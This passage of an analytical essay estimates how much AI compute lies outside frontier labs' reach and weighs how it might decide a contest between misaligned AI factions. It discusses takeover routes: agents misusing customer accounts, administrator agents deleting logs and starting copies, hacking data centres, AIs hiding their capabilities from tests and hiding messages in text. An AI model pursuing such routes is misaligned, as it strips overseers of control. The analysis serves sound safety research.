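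Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to count. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. American companies such as Together AI and Fireworks also run Chinese models on American chips.

American companies are choosing to install Chinese models, so a faction made up of copies of a Chinese model could already have copies running in the United States, even if its developer owned no machines there. Being located in the United States therefore does little to keep compute out of such a faction's reach. Nobody has published an estimate of how much compute these Chinese models use.

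### Serving a model and controlling the machine

Even if that number were known, subtracting all of it from the outside share would be a mistake. To serve a model, a company loads a copy of its weights onto chips and runs software that passes customers' requests to the model and sends back the answers. The people who manage that software decide how many copies run, how long each answer can be and when to replace the model. A copy answering a question about tax law uses the chips for a few seconds, and only to write the answer.

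Developers can also lack control of the machines their cloud partners use to serve models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI or Anthropic may be unable to switch those machines to research. An AI that had won over OpenAI's managers still couldn't use Microsoft's serving machines to train a successor unless Microsoft agreed.

Developers of open-weight models have even less control, since they can't change or withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. The Chinese company Moonshot AI requires firms that serve its Kimi K3 model to negotiate with it once their annual sales exceed $20 million. That requirement may bring Moonshot some revenue, but it doesn't give the company access to those firms' servers.

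An AI agent has more freedom than a chatbot because customers let it run programs and use their accounts, sometimes for hours. A misaligned agent could do some work of its own during that time, or use a customer's account to rent more machines. It would have only the permissions and budget the customer gave it, unless it found a way around them. Many such agents could together use a lot of compute if they cooperated, but they would need to communicate without their customers noticing.

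A model has much more control over a data centre if it helps to administer it. An agent with administrator permissions could start copies of itself, delete records of its actions or lock out a rival. If its administrators rely on an agent, a cluster that never runs a frontier model for customers could be easier for an AI to take over than a cluster that runs thousands of copies but whose administrators don't rely on one.

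### What the evidence on hacking shows

An AI might also break into machines whose owners never gave it access. Recent tests have made this more plausible. The UK government's AI Security Institute examines advanced models, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

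The simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests the institute deliberately left a weakness for models to find, but it didn't in this one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. Both models did original security research during the test, which the institute hadn't seen before in its simulated networks.

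The test was easier than a real attack on a large data centre would be. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after getting a first foothold.

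These conditions don't all matter equally for a misaligned AI. Safeguards on OpenAI's service could stop a model while it ran there, but a stolen copy running elsewhere might have none. The extra starting access also has a real-world parallel, because companies now give AI agents access to their internal systems. The result may therefore be a better guide to what a deployed agent could do from inside a company than to what an AI could do from outside.

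The biggest reason for caution in applying the result to guarded data centres is that there were no defenders. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from the older model's 85%. But it scored 52% on avoiding detection, almost the same as the older model's 51%, and it didn't succeed against fully hardened targets.

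Irregular's finding may seem to contradict the institute's, which supports OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without help. The Zero Energy result supports the claim about new attacks, but a simulation of one company can't show how a model would do against many real systems. Irregular may also have set a higher standard for "fully hardened".

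To make use of a network's compute, an intruder has to keep its access after breaking in. Training a model on stolen chips could take weeks, and if those chips were already busy, the owner's jobs would slow down or stop. Staff would have many chances to notice, and they could disconnect the machines or cut the power. An intruder could more easily steal files, use idle chips for a while or sabotage the machines so that nobody could use them. The Zero Energy test didn't measure whether the models could keep their access once somebody tried to remove them.

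Smaller owners are probably in more danger. Attacking a thousand networks like Zero Energy at $168 each would cost $168,000, far less than a single server full of advanced chips. Persuading a thousand owners one by one would be slow, but copies of an AI could attack them all at once. Dividing compute among many owners therefore protects it much less against hacking than against persuasion.

Recent incidents have mostly involved simple weaknesses. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploited new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’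 in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Careful owners can fix simple weaknesses, though those with few staff are likely to miss some.

Open-weight models may soon have similar abilities. In tests during 2025, the best of them were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber skills. By July 2026 the AI Security Institute had found a narrower gap, but it warned that open-weight models might not keep up with the latest jumps in ability. If the gap stays below ten months, people could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of 2027 and run it without safeguards.

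Hacking and persuasion would probably threaten different parts of the world's compute. An AI that won over a few senior managers could gain control of a hyperscaler's fleet, even though hyperscalers have some of the best technical defences. Hacking would be most useful against the small owners who hold the last 9 to 12% of compute, except where their machines are air-gapped. There is no public count of air-gapped machines.

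### The compute nobody has counted

The share of the world's AI compute outside the reach of all five laboratories' AIs was probably closer to half than to a tenth at the end of 2025, assuming that Google and Meta would support their own models and most other owners would stay neutral. It would approach a tenth only if several large companies and China took sides. Successful hacking could reduce any of these figures, but there isn't enough evidence to say by how much.

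People who wanted compute they could trust during a contest between AIs would find it most useful to know how much compute runs no frontier model and is managed by people who don't use one. No company or research group publishes this figure. Epoch AI's data cover who owns and uses compute, but not what software manages the machines.

Cloud companies could probably supply part of the answer, because they know which machines they use to serve other developers' models. They know less about what runs on machines that customers rent whole. Finding out which clusters depend on AI to administer them would be harder still. A university's cluster might run only climate simulations, while one of its engineers uses a coding agent to install security updates. The university may have no record of that, so somebody would have to check each site before relying on it.

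## Whether outside compute would decide a contest

If two AIs were nearly tied, a very small amount of outside compute could change which one was ahead. But a slight lead might not be enough to win, and nobody knows how large a lead an AI would need.

### How much compute would change the result

Suppose two equally capable AI factions had the compute that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used in December 2025, 1.74 million and 1.58 million H100e respectively. The difference is 0.16 million H100e, or 1% of the compute then running. If the side with more compute always won, a neutral holder with slightly more than that difference could make the smaller faction win by siding with it.

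The amount rises quickly if winning takes a larger advantage. If a faction needs k times its rival's compute, then:

compute to add = (k × rival's compute) − own compute

With k = 3, the larger faction would have to add (3 × 1.58) − 1.74 = 3.0 million H100e, and the smaller one 3.64 million. The thresholds in this table are assumptions, because there is no evidence for any particular value:

| Advantage needed | Larger faction must add (millions of H100e) | Share of world's running compute | Or its rival must lose (millions of H100e) |
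|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.63 | 4% | 0.42 |
| 2 times | 1.42 | 9% | 0.71 |
| 3 times | 3.00 | 19% | 1.00 |
| 5 times | 6.16 | 39% | 1.23 |

Taking compute away from a rival helps a faction more than adding the same amount to its own. The larger faction would reach a threefold advantage if it added 3.0 million H100e, if 1.0 million of its rival's were switched off, or if 0.75 million moved from its rival to it. A government or cloud company that could only cut the power might therefore affect the result more than one with spare machines to offer.

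Errors in the estimates also matter more at higher thresholds. Depending on where each laboratory's compute falls within Epoch AI's intervals, OpenAI's faction would need to add between 0.8 and 6.4 million H100e for a threefold advantage.

About 12.7 million H100e were running outside both laboratories, but much of this would be worth less to a faction than its own machines. Some chips wouldn't run its software, and some owners could spare only part of their fleets. If a holder kept control of its machines and ran its own, weaker AI on a faction's behalf, each chip would also do less useful work. A rough correction is:

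effective compute = compute held × usable share × productivity of the AI running on it

Suppose half the outside compute is usable and the AI running on it gets half as much done per chip. Each outside H100e then counts as a quarter of an H100e. Breaking the tie would take 0.64 million outside H100e, which one large neocloud could supply. A threefold advantage would take 12 million, nearly everything outside the two laboratories. These figures may be too low, because a weaker AI can't do some tasks however many copies work on them.

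The holder could avoid losing productivity by letting the faction run its own AI on the machines, but the holder would then give up control of them.

### When a small holder matters

A swing holder is pivotal if its choice changes who wins, not just who is ahead. Suppose faction A has 1.74 million H100e, faction B has 1.58 million and a neutral company, C, has 0.2 million. A side wins if it has more than 1.76 million, half of the total. A alone falls just short, but any two of the three would win together, so C's support matters as much as A's or B's even though C has 6% of the compute.

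If A instead had 2.0 million, B 1.0 million and C 0.9 million, A would have a majority on its own. C would have no influence on the result, even though it would have more than four times as much compute as before.

C's influence in the first case also depends on the rule that the side with more compute always wins. Suppose instead that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the compute. B's chance would be about 45% if C joined A and 51% if C joined B, so C's choice would shift B's chance by only about six percentage points, which is C's share of the compute. The all-or-nothing rule might suit a race to be first to a decisive technology, but the proportional rule seems more realistic for a long struggle in which luck, mistakes and human allies also matter.

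C's help is worth very different amounts to B under the two rules. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard bargaining model of war to conflict between AIs and people, and the model can also describe a conflict between two AIs. A side that fights expects to get p × (1 − d) of the resources, where p is its chance of winning and d is the share that the war destroys. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, raising B's chance of winning by six percentage points is worth a little under 5% of them, so B would have no reason to offer C more than that. If C's choice decided the war, B could rationally offer up to 80%.

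Competition between holders could reduce what each can demand for its compute. Suppose a fourth party, D, also has 0.2 million H100e, so a majority is now 1.86 million. A can win with the help of either C or D, so neither can demand much from it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves more generally that if an AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups of people, each group is no better off than it would be without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input.

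The holders could respond by forming a coalition and selling together. This would be difficult for the hundreds of small owners described earlier, and easier for SpaceX and a few cloud companies. But the benefits might go only to the coalition. In an example Mohseni calculates, a small group that controls something an AI depends on stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent. Well before that point, everyone else needs the AI to care about them. A company with pivotal compute could bargain for its own shareholders and leave the rest of humanity with nothing.

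### What more compute would give an AI

An AI could use extra compute to run more copies of itself or to do faster research on better AI.

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that an AI with only human-level abilities could be dangerous because there would be so many copies of it. Training an AI takes far more computation than running one copy, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have the hardware to run a huge number. Using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

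Karnofsky's calculation assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036, after a very large training run, so it would give too high a figure for the fleets of 2025. Dean's compute forecast, published with *AI 2027*, gives a smaller number for the end of 2027. Dean projects that the leading company will then use about 15 million H100e, 6% of them to run AI researchers. According to the forecast's summary, this would support about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, but its detailed table gives 600,000 somewhat slower copies.

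Both figures come to very roughly one copy per H100e. At that rate, the 0.16 million H100e between OpenAI and DeepMind would run 100,000 to 160,000 copies. This assumes specialised chips and much more efficient models than those of 2025.

A faction could also choose between more copies and faster ones. In an example from Dean, 1,000 of the specialised chips could run 440,000 copies of a large model, each producing 45 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. The same chips could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but together they would produce only about a fifteenth as much text. Many slow copies would suit tasks that can be done separately, such as contacting people or probing networks for weaknesses, while a few fast ones would be better for reacting to a rival's moves.

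Even so, Dean expects the leading company to keep only 6% of its compute for AI researchers, because they would also need compute for experiments to test their ideas. In the forecast, experiments use 35% by the end of 2027. A faction that gained compute would probably have to divide it similarly.

Using compute for research is also a slow way to gain power. In *AI 2027*, even a fivefold advantage in compute takes months to become decisive. If a contest lasted only a few days, extra compute would mainly help an AI by letting it run more copies of itself. Small holders' scattered machines would be most useful in that case, since they are poorly suited to training but can run copies. The AI would still have to install itself on them in time.

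### Whether a majority of the compute would protect people

If people held most of the world's compute and had trustworthy AIs to run on it, they might not need to bargain with any faction. Paul Christiano (2019) describes the idea behind this hope in *The strategy-stealing assumption*: whatever strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a similarly sized group of people could use a comparable one to gain a similar amount. Christiano uses "influence" to mean things that are useful for many goals, such as money, hardware and knowledge.

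The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy what the AI does. On average, every group should end up with as much as the AI, so people would keep about 99% of the total. They could do even better by cooperating to shut the AI down.

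The five leading laboratories used 38% of running compute in December 2025. By the same reasoning, the owners of the other 62% could expect to keep about 62% of the influence. To copy an AI's strategy, though, they would need loyal AIs about as capable as the factions'. If all AIs that capable were misaligned, running them on outside compute would strengthen the factions. The owners could instead use older models that they trusted more, but each chip would then achieve less.

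Christiano described the assumption as something to grant when testing whether a method of aligning AI would lead to a good outcome. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai suggested treating it as a goal, and Christiano agreed that the goal needed a better name. Wei Dai also objected that people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that their AI could understand it for them, which answers the objection only if alignment works. He said the AI would know as much as a misaligned AI about which resources were worth having, and would gather them while keeping its users in control.

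More skilled groups have sometimes beaten larger ones. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes the Battle of Hastings in 1066, where a few thousand Normans and their allies defeated an army drawn from a much larger kingdom. The Normans then reorganised land ownership, law and the Church so that they held power through their own networks. The English couldn't copy the Normans' tactics mid-battle, and people with more compute than an AI might also learn its methods too late.

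A surprise attack is a more serious problem for strategy-stealing. An AI with 1% of the world's compute might disable or kill most of its opponents in one strike, leaving nobody to copy it. People could use the same strategy only by striking first, so they would have to know the AI was dangerous. Karnofsky describes how AIs might hide this by using a company's servers for their own plans while making the servers look busy with the company's work.

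Tests may not reveal how capable an AI is. Mohseni models a situation in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. In the model, if highly capable AIs are fairly rare and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their ability, whether or not they are aligned. The owners of outside compute might then know how many chips each faction had but not which faction was stronger.

The copying argument also works best when one side's gain is always the other's loss. War can leave both sides worse off, so an AI that cares less about destruction can make threats that people wouldn't want to copy. Such threats are largely how the weaker AIs in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario win three-quarters of space. Christiano raises a more ordinary worry, that some people will hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

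### Why rival AIs might deal with each other

In the first three-party example, factions A and B could also join forces against C, with 3.32 million H100e to C's 0.2 million. C is pivotal only while A and B can't reach an agreement, and AIs might find it easier to make a deal with each other than with people.

AIs could exchange thousands of proposals in the time a company's board takes to discuss one. They might hide messages in ordinary text without people detecting them. If they could inspect each other's code, or reasoned in similar ways, they might also be able to predict whether their counterparts would keep a promise. Humans would get fewer chances to argue for their interests, and might learn about an agreement only after it had taken effect.

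Suppose C offers B its machines in return for a permanent human say in government. B can take the offer to A and ask for a better one. A might give B a larger share of the future to prevent the alliance, and neither A nor B would have to give C anything. C's offer would then have improved B's position without helping any people.

Powerful states have treated weaker peoples this way. In the Scramble for Africa, rival European powers took over most of the continent, and their rivalry didn't save most African states. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the Scramble as an example of several technologically superior groups facing a weaker one.

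AIs might even merge. In the AI Futures Project's story, two misaligned AIs combine hundreds of thousands of copies of both into a single entity to prevent betrayal. Humans couldn't easily join such a merger. Thane Ruthenis's objection to the settlements in *AI 2027* applies here, since people without advanced AI of their own would struggle to check what they were agreeing to.

Karnofsky argues that having AIs in many companies and countries is little protection if they are willing to cooperate against people. The outcome would then depend on the AIs' combined resources. This argument relies heavily on cooperation, which AIs with conflicting goals could have good reasons to refuse.

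### Promises made while power is shifting

Even if a faction preferred to deal with people, people might have no reason to believe its promises. Goldstein argues that a bargain is hard to keep if one side expects to become much stronger. In this model of war, if each side had a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each would expect to get 40% by fighting. Both would therefore prefer an equal split.

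Now suppose the people hand over their compute as part of the deal, and the faction's chance of winning rises to 90%. The faction could then expect 72% from a war, so it would no longer accept half, and the people would get at most 28%. If the people foresaw this, they would refuse the original deal or attack while the odds were still even.

Goldstein expects AIs' power to shift unusually fast. More compute tends to make them more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may be able to improve themselves. Some deals can also shift power directly. When two countries dispute high ground, as Israel and its neighbours did over the Golan Heights, whoever gets it becomes stronger and can demand more. Goldstein sees the same problem in bargaining over an AI's right to improve itself. Deals that hand over compute also have this problem, because compute is a source of power.

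People would also have trouble making credible promises. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that if people promised never to shut an AI down, it couldn't trust them to keep that promise as AI became more capable. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

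Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that people and AIs can make many small trades. For example, people might provide computing power for an AI's own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Each side could stop trading if the other cheated, so the expected value of future trade would give both a reason to behave. Courts couldn't enforce a mutual promise not to destroy each other, because after a breach the injured side might not survive to sue.

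This gives holders of compute a reason to rent out machines for short periods and keep the ability to switch them off. SpaceX's leases already allow either side to leave with 90 days' notice. A short lease would limit what an AI could gain before the owner reacted, but the AI might need only a month to train a better successor or copy itself elsewhere, and ending the lease wouldn't undo either.

Repeated trade also works only while the AI wants something that people have. Salib and Goldstein accept that the most powerful AIs may need nothing from humans. Mohseni gives a limit for an AI that doesn't care about people and that they have no way to harm:

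largest share it would leave to people = 1 − its independence

An AI's independence is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. An AI that could produce 95% alone would leave people at most 5% of the resources. Competition between AIs for human partners could raise the human share to that limit but no further.

If the rival AIs were otherwise evenly matched, outside compute might decide the winner, so an AI could depend heavily on the owners of that compute for a while. Once it had won, it would need them much less. People would therefore need to receive something lasting before the contest was over.

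### What people could still offer

AIs may distrust each other for many of the reasons they distrust people. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that promises between AI agents can be "cheap talk". Anyone can start or stop an agent, so it may have no lasting reputation to protect.

Copies of one model may not agree among themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of Claude booking a flight for the same trip, one told to book Istanbul and the other Copenhagen. An AI that is unsure what its potential partners want will protect itself, as people do. Such conflict and caution are probably less likely among copies that share a deep long-term goal than among copies that are only following different instructions.

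Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even superintelligent AIs could fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. There are usually many possible deals, and each side favours a different one. An AI might commit to rejecting any offer it considers unfair, so that others can't exploit it, while its rival has a different idea of fairness. The two AIs could also disagree about whether a threat is a bluff. A rule for settling such disputes would favour one side, so they would have to bargain over the rule too.

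The risk is greatest when separate developers train the AIs, because the AIs may never have learned to deal with each other. As a human comparison, the Center on Long-Term Risk cites experiments in which one person proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Western students offered 42 to 48% on average, while average offers in 15 small societies ranged from 25 to 57%. These results show that a sense of fairness can depend on upbringing, but they are weak evidence about AIs, which might study one another before making an offer.

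Distrust between AIs would make human help more valuable, but it would also make war between the AIs more likely. The conflict people were bargaining to join might destroy the data centres they were offering.

Humans have some advantages as partners, including courts, property law and public institutions with long records. A faction that breaks laws and deceives its developers to gain power gives other AIs a reason to doubt its promises. A misaligned AI could also expose a rival's plot in return for compute or legal protection, and only one company or government would need to accept the deal.

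People might be able to meet the AI's terms if it wanted a limited amount of something, such as a guaranteed supply of compute for one project. An AI that always wanted more would be much harder to satisfy, since few people could credibly offer it a large part of the future. People would also have to judge whether the AI's accusations were true, and a sufficiently capable AI might be able to fake the evidence.

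All these options work better early on, while AIs still depend on people for chips, electricity and legal protection. Mohseni recommends binding AIs to future terms while people can still halt development, because terms set later will reflect the AIs' greater bargaining power. Enforcement is the hardest part, since an AI might later outwit whoever was enforcing the terms. Cloud companies could at least agree in advance on when they would cut off an AI or refuse to move a rival's machines to it. Such an agreement would help them act together and wouldn't require trusting an AI's promises.

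## How fast the outside share shrinks

An owner of AI chips that stops buying more loses about 60% of its share of the world's AI compute every year, because everyone else keeps adding machines. The share outside the AI laboratories' reach also shrinks when they take a growing part of the new machines, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done since 2025.

### Growth rates for sales and for the stock

Epoch AI estimates that AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which means it doubled every seven months. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI gives a lower rate of 2.5 times a year since 2024.

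Both rates describe the compute sold in each quarter, although Epoch AI presents the 3.3 figure as growth in total capacity. They differ mainly because only the longer period includes 2023. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold that year, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

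A holder's share depends on the total stock, which grows at a slightly different rate from quarterly sales:

stock's growth factor = 1 + (compute added during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023 and 6.9 million a year later. The stock therefore grew by a factor of 4.3 in 2024 and 2.9 in 2025, when it reached 20 million. The 2024 figure slightly overstates growth because the data for 2022 and 2023 cover only Nvidia and Google.

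If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the 33 million H100e expected in 2026 would be followed by 82 million in 2027. The stock would grow 2.65 times in 2026, to about 53 million, and 2.55 times in 2027, to about 135 million. So 2.5 or 2.6 is a better estimate of the stock's annual growth factor over the next year or two than 3.3.

Shipments of Google's chips have recently grown much faster than that. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined compute doubled because the chips were also more powerful on average, at about 2.5 H100e each instead of 2.1.

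If world sales followed the 2.5-times trend, TPUs made up about 25% of the compute sold that quarter. TPU shipments doubled that quarter, but this pace is unlikely to continue, since it would multiply them by 16 in a year. Even if shipments stayed at 2 million H100e a quarter, Broadcom would deliver 8 million a year, more than Google's fleet at the end of 2025. Much of this compute will go to Google and Anthropic, which both have leading models.

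### What happens to a fleet that stops growing

If a holder keeps its machines but adds none, its share falls by the growth factor of the world's stock each year:

share after n years = starting share ÷ (growth factor)ⁿ

| Growth of the world's stock | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 20% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| 2.65 times, then 2.55 times | 20% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
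| 3.3 times a year | 20% | 6.1% | 1.8% |

Small owners held roughly 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had all stopped buying then, they would still have about 4 million H100e at the end of 2027, but that would be only about 3% of the total.

A fleet that grows can lose share too:

new share = old share × (fleet's growth factor ÷ world's growth factor)

CoreWeave's expansion plans could multiply its running fleet by about 2.3 during 2026. If the trend above continues and installation takes one quarter, the world's running stock would multiply by about 2.6, from 16 million to 42 million. CoreWeave's share would fall from 4.9% to 4.3%.

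If the world's compute grows 2.5 times in a year, the owner of a million H100e has to buy another 1.5 million to keep the same share. At Epoch AI's price of about $37,000 per B200, the chips alone would cost roughly $22 billion. A university or a small country is unlikely to spend that much.

Epoch AI finds that the record for compute in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record then was about 80,000 H100e, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger. A cluster that could have trained one of the world's largest models two years ago may now be too small to compete.

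If owners other than the five hyperscalers keep buying about 32% of new compute, as they probably did in the quarter to October 2026, their combined share will rise slightly from 29%. But neoclouds probably made many of these purchases, and they rent many of their machines to AI developers. So the group could hold the same share of compute while the share it could offer an outsider falls.

### How much the laboratories could absorb

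In an illustration from May 2026, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute, and that their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, while the world's triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five.

The illustration also implies how much of the new compute they would have to take:

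| Years from the start | Share of the world's compute | Share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

By the fifth year, the two companies would need nearly every new chip in the world. After that, they couldn't keep growing faster than everyone else unless they took over machines others were already using. Their growth would have to slow to the pace of chip production, or production would have to speed up.

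There is little historical evidence for this pattern. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.8 times in 2024, but the world's running stock probably grew nearly fivefold, so OpenAI's share fell. It then rose to about 11% in 2025. Epoch AI warns that there isn't enough data to draw stable trend lines.

Spending in 2026 suggests that the two companies are still gaining share. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been roughly tripling each year. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount.

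If each company's compute grew as fast as its spending during 2026, OpenAI would finish the year with about 5.2 million H100e and Anthropic with 4.8 million. Their combined 10 million would be 24% of the roughly 42 million running worldwide, up from 18% a year earlier, and they would have taken about 27% of the compute added that year. Their compute and the world's would both have grown more slowly than in Epoch AI's illustration, but their share would have risen at almost the same rate.

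Forecasts of electrical capacity give a slightly higher figure. Outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI reads this as another year of roughly fourfold growth in compute, which would give the two companies about 11.7 million H100e, or 28% of the running stock. They would have taken about a third of the new compute.

Spending can be a poor guide to compute because prices change. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so compute has usually grown faster than spending, but rental prices rose in 2026. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese business report on Anthropic's accounts, says that Anthropic spent $5 billion of its third-quarter bill on short-term commitments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company as saying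 that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals.

Anthropic's June lease from SpaceX gives an idea of how much more. It cost about $2,400 a month per H100e, nearly two and a half times the $1.34 an hour (about $980 a month) that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's contracts. If Anthropic paid the SpaceX price for its short-term compute and Epoch AI's price for the rest, its spending would have covered about 2.4 million H100e. If it paid Epoch AI's price for everything, its spending would have covered 3.4 million. That is between 8% and 12% of the roughly 29 million H100e running in mid-August, compared with Anthropic's 7% share in December 2025. Its share has probably risen, but perhaps by much less than its spending suggests.

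The two companies can pay more than most buyers because their sales are growing so fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that their combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. High prices give owners a reason to rent out machines they had planned to use themselves, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1, so the two companies can absorb more compute without waiting for new chips.

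The outside share would fall fastest if all five leading laboratories grew at the pace in Epoch AI's illustration. They used 38% of running compute at the end of 2025, which left 62% outside their reach. At that pace, the outside share would fall to 49% after one year and 32% after two. The laboratories couldn't keep up the pace in the third year, because they would need slightly more than all the world's new compute.

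Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory kept up that pace in 2025, but SpaceXAI has since rented out most of its new machines. The outside share is therefore likely to shrink more slowly than calculated here.

Growth also raises the amount of compute needed to break a tie. If OpenAI's and DeepMind's compute both grew fourfold a year, OpenAI's lead would rise from 160,000 H100e at the end of 2025 to 640,000 at the end of 2026 and 2.6 million at the end of 2027. The 600,000 H100e of Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong would have been almost four times the 2025 lead, but they would be slightly less than the 2026 lead and less than a quarter of the 2027 lead.

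### Why older machines lose more than arithmetic suggests

Shares measured in H100e probably understate how quickly older fleets lose value for running AI agents, because the world's capacity for that work has grown faster than its 8-bit compute.

An agent working through a long task keeps a lot of information in memory and has to read it again for each new piece of text it writes. Faster arithmetic doesn't help a chip that is waiting for this data, so Epoch AI included memory and communication between chips in its Inference Performance Index.

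Suppose a fleet can run 20% of the world's agents and gets no new hardware. Li found yearly growth of 4.6 times for agent capacity and 2.6 times for 8-bit compute. At those rates, the fleet's share of agent capacity would fall to 4.3% after one year and to less than 1% after two. A 20% share of 8-bit compute would fall to 7.7% after one year and to about 3% after two.

This matters for small holders because their scattered machines are best suited to running copies of a finished model. If their chips are older than average, they start with a smaller share of agent capacity than their H100e total implies, and that share shrinks faster. CoreWeave and other neoclouds that buy the newest systems don't have this problem.

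The 4.6 figure covers only one year and one kind of work, so it may not hold in later years. It could also overstate the loss if better software later makes old chips more productive. Software that helped old and new chips equally would let every fleet run more agents without changing anyone's share.

### How the AI 2027 compute forecast has done

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted both the growth of the world's compute and its concentration in a few laboratories. So far it has been too low on growth:

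| World stock of AI compute | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate, or its trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.9 million |
| End of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| End of 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million |
| End of 2027 | 100 million | about 135 million |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% below Epoch AI's estimate, partly because Dean started with a higher total for 2024. Dean expected that total to grow 2.1 times in 2025, whereas Epoch AI's grew 2.9 times. Dean also left out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, which Epoch AI counts, so the two series aren't exactly comparable. The world could reach 100 million H100e around the end of 2027 even if growth slowed, because annual additions would only have to double each year.

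Concentration has followed the forecast more closely. Dean expected each of the two or three largest laboratories to have 15 to 20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, and expected the leading company's share to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 7 and 8% a year later. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 9% of all the compute sold and 11% of the compute that was running.

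OpenAI's internal plans would bring it close to the range for 2027. It expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts that year, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, 12 GW would provide about 14.5 million H100e, or roughly 14% of the 107 million that might be running by then. More efficient chips would raise that share. Anthropic would need to grow faster than OpenAI to reach the same level, and its spending has been growing faster.

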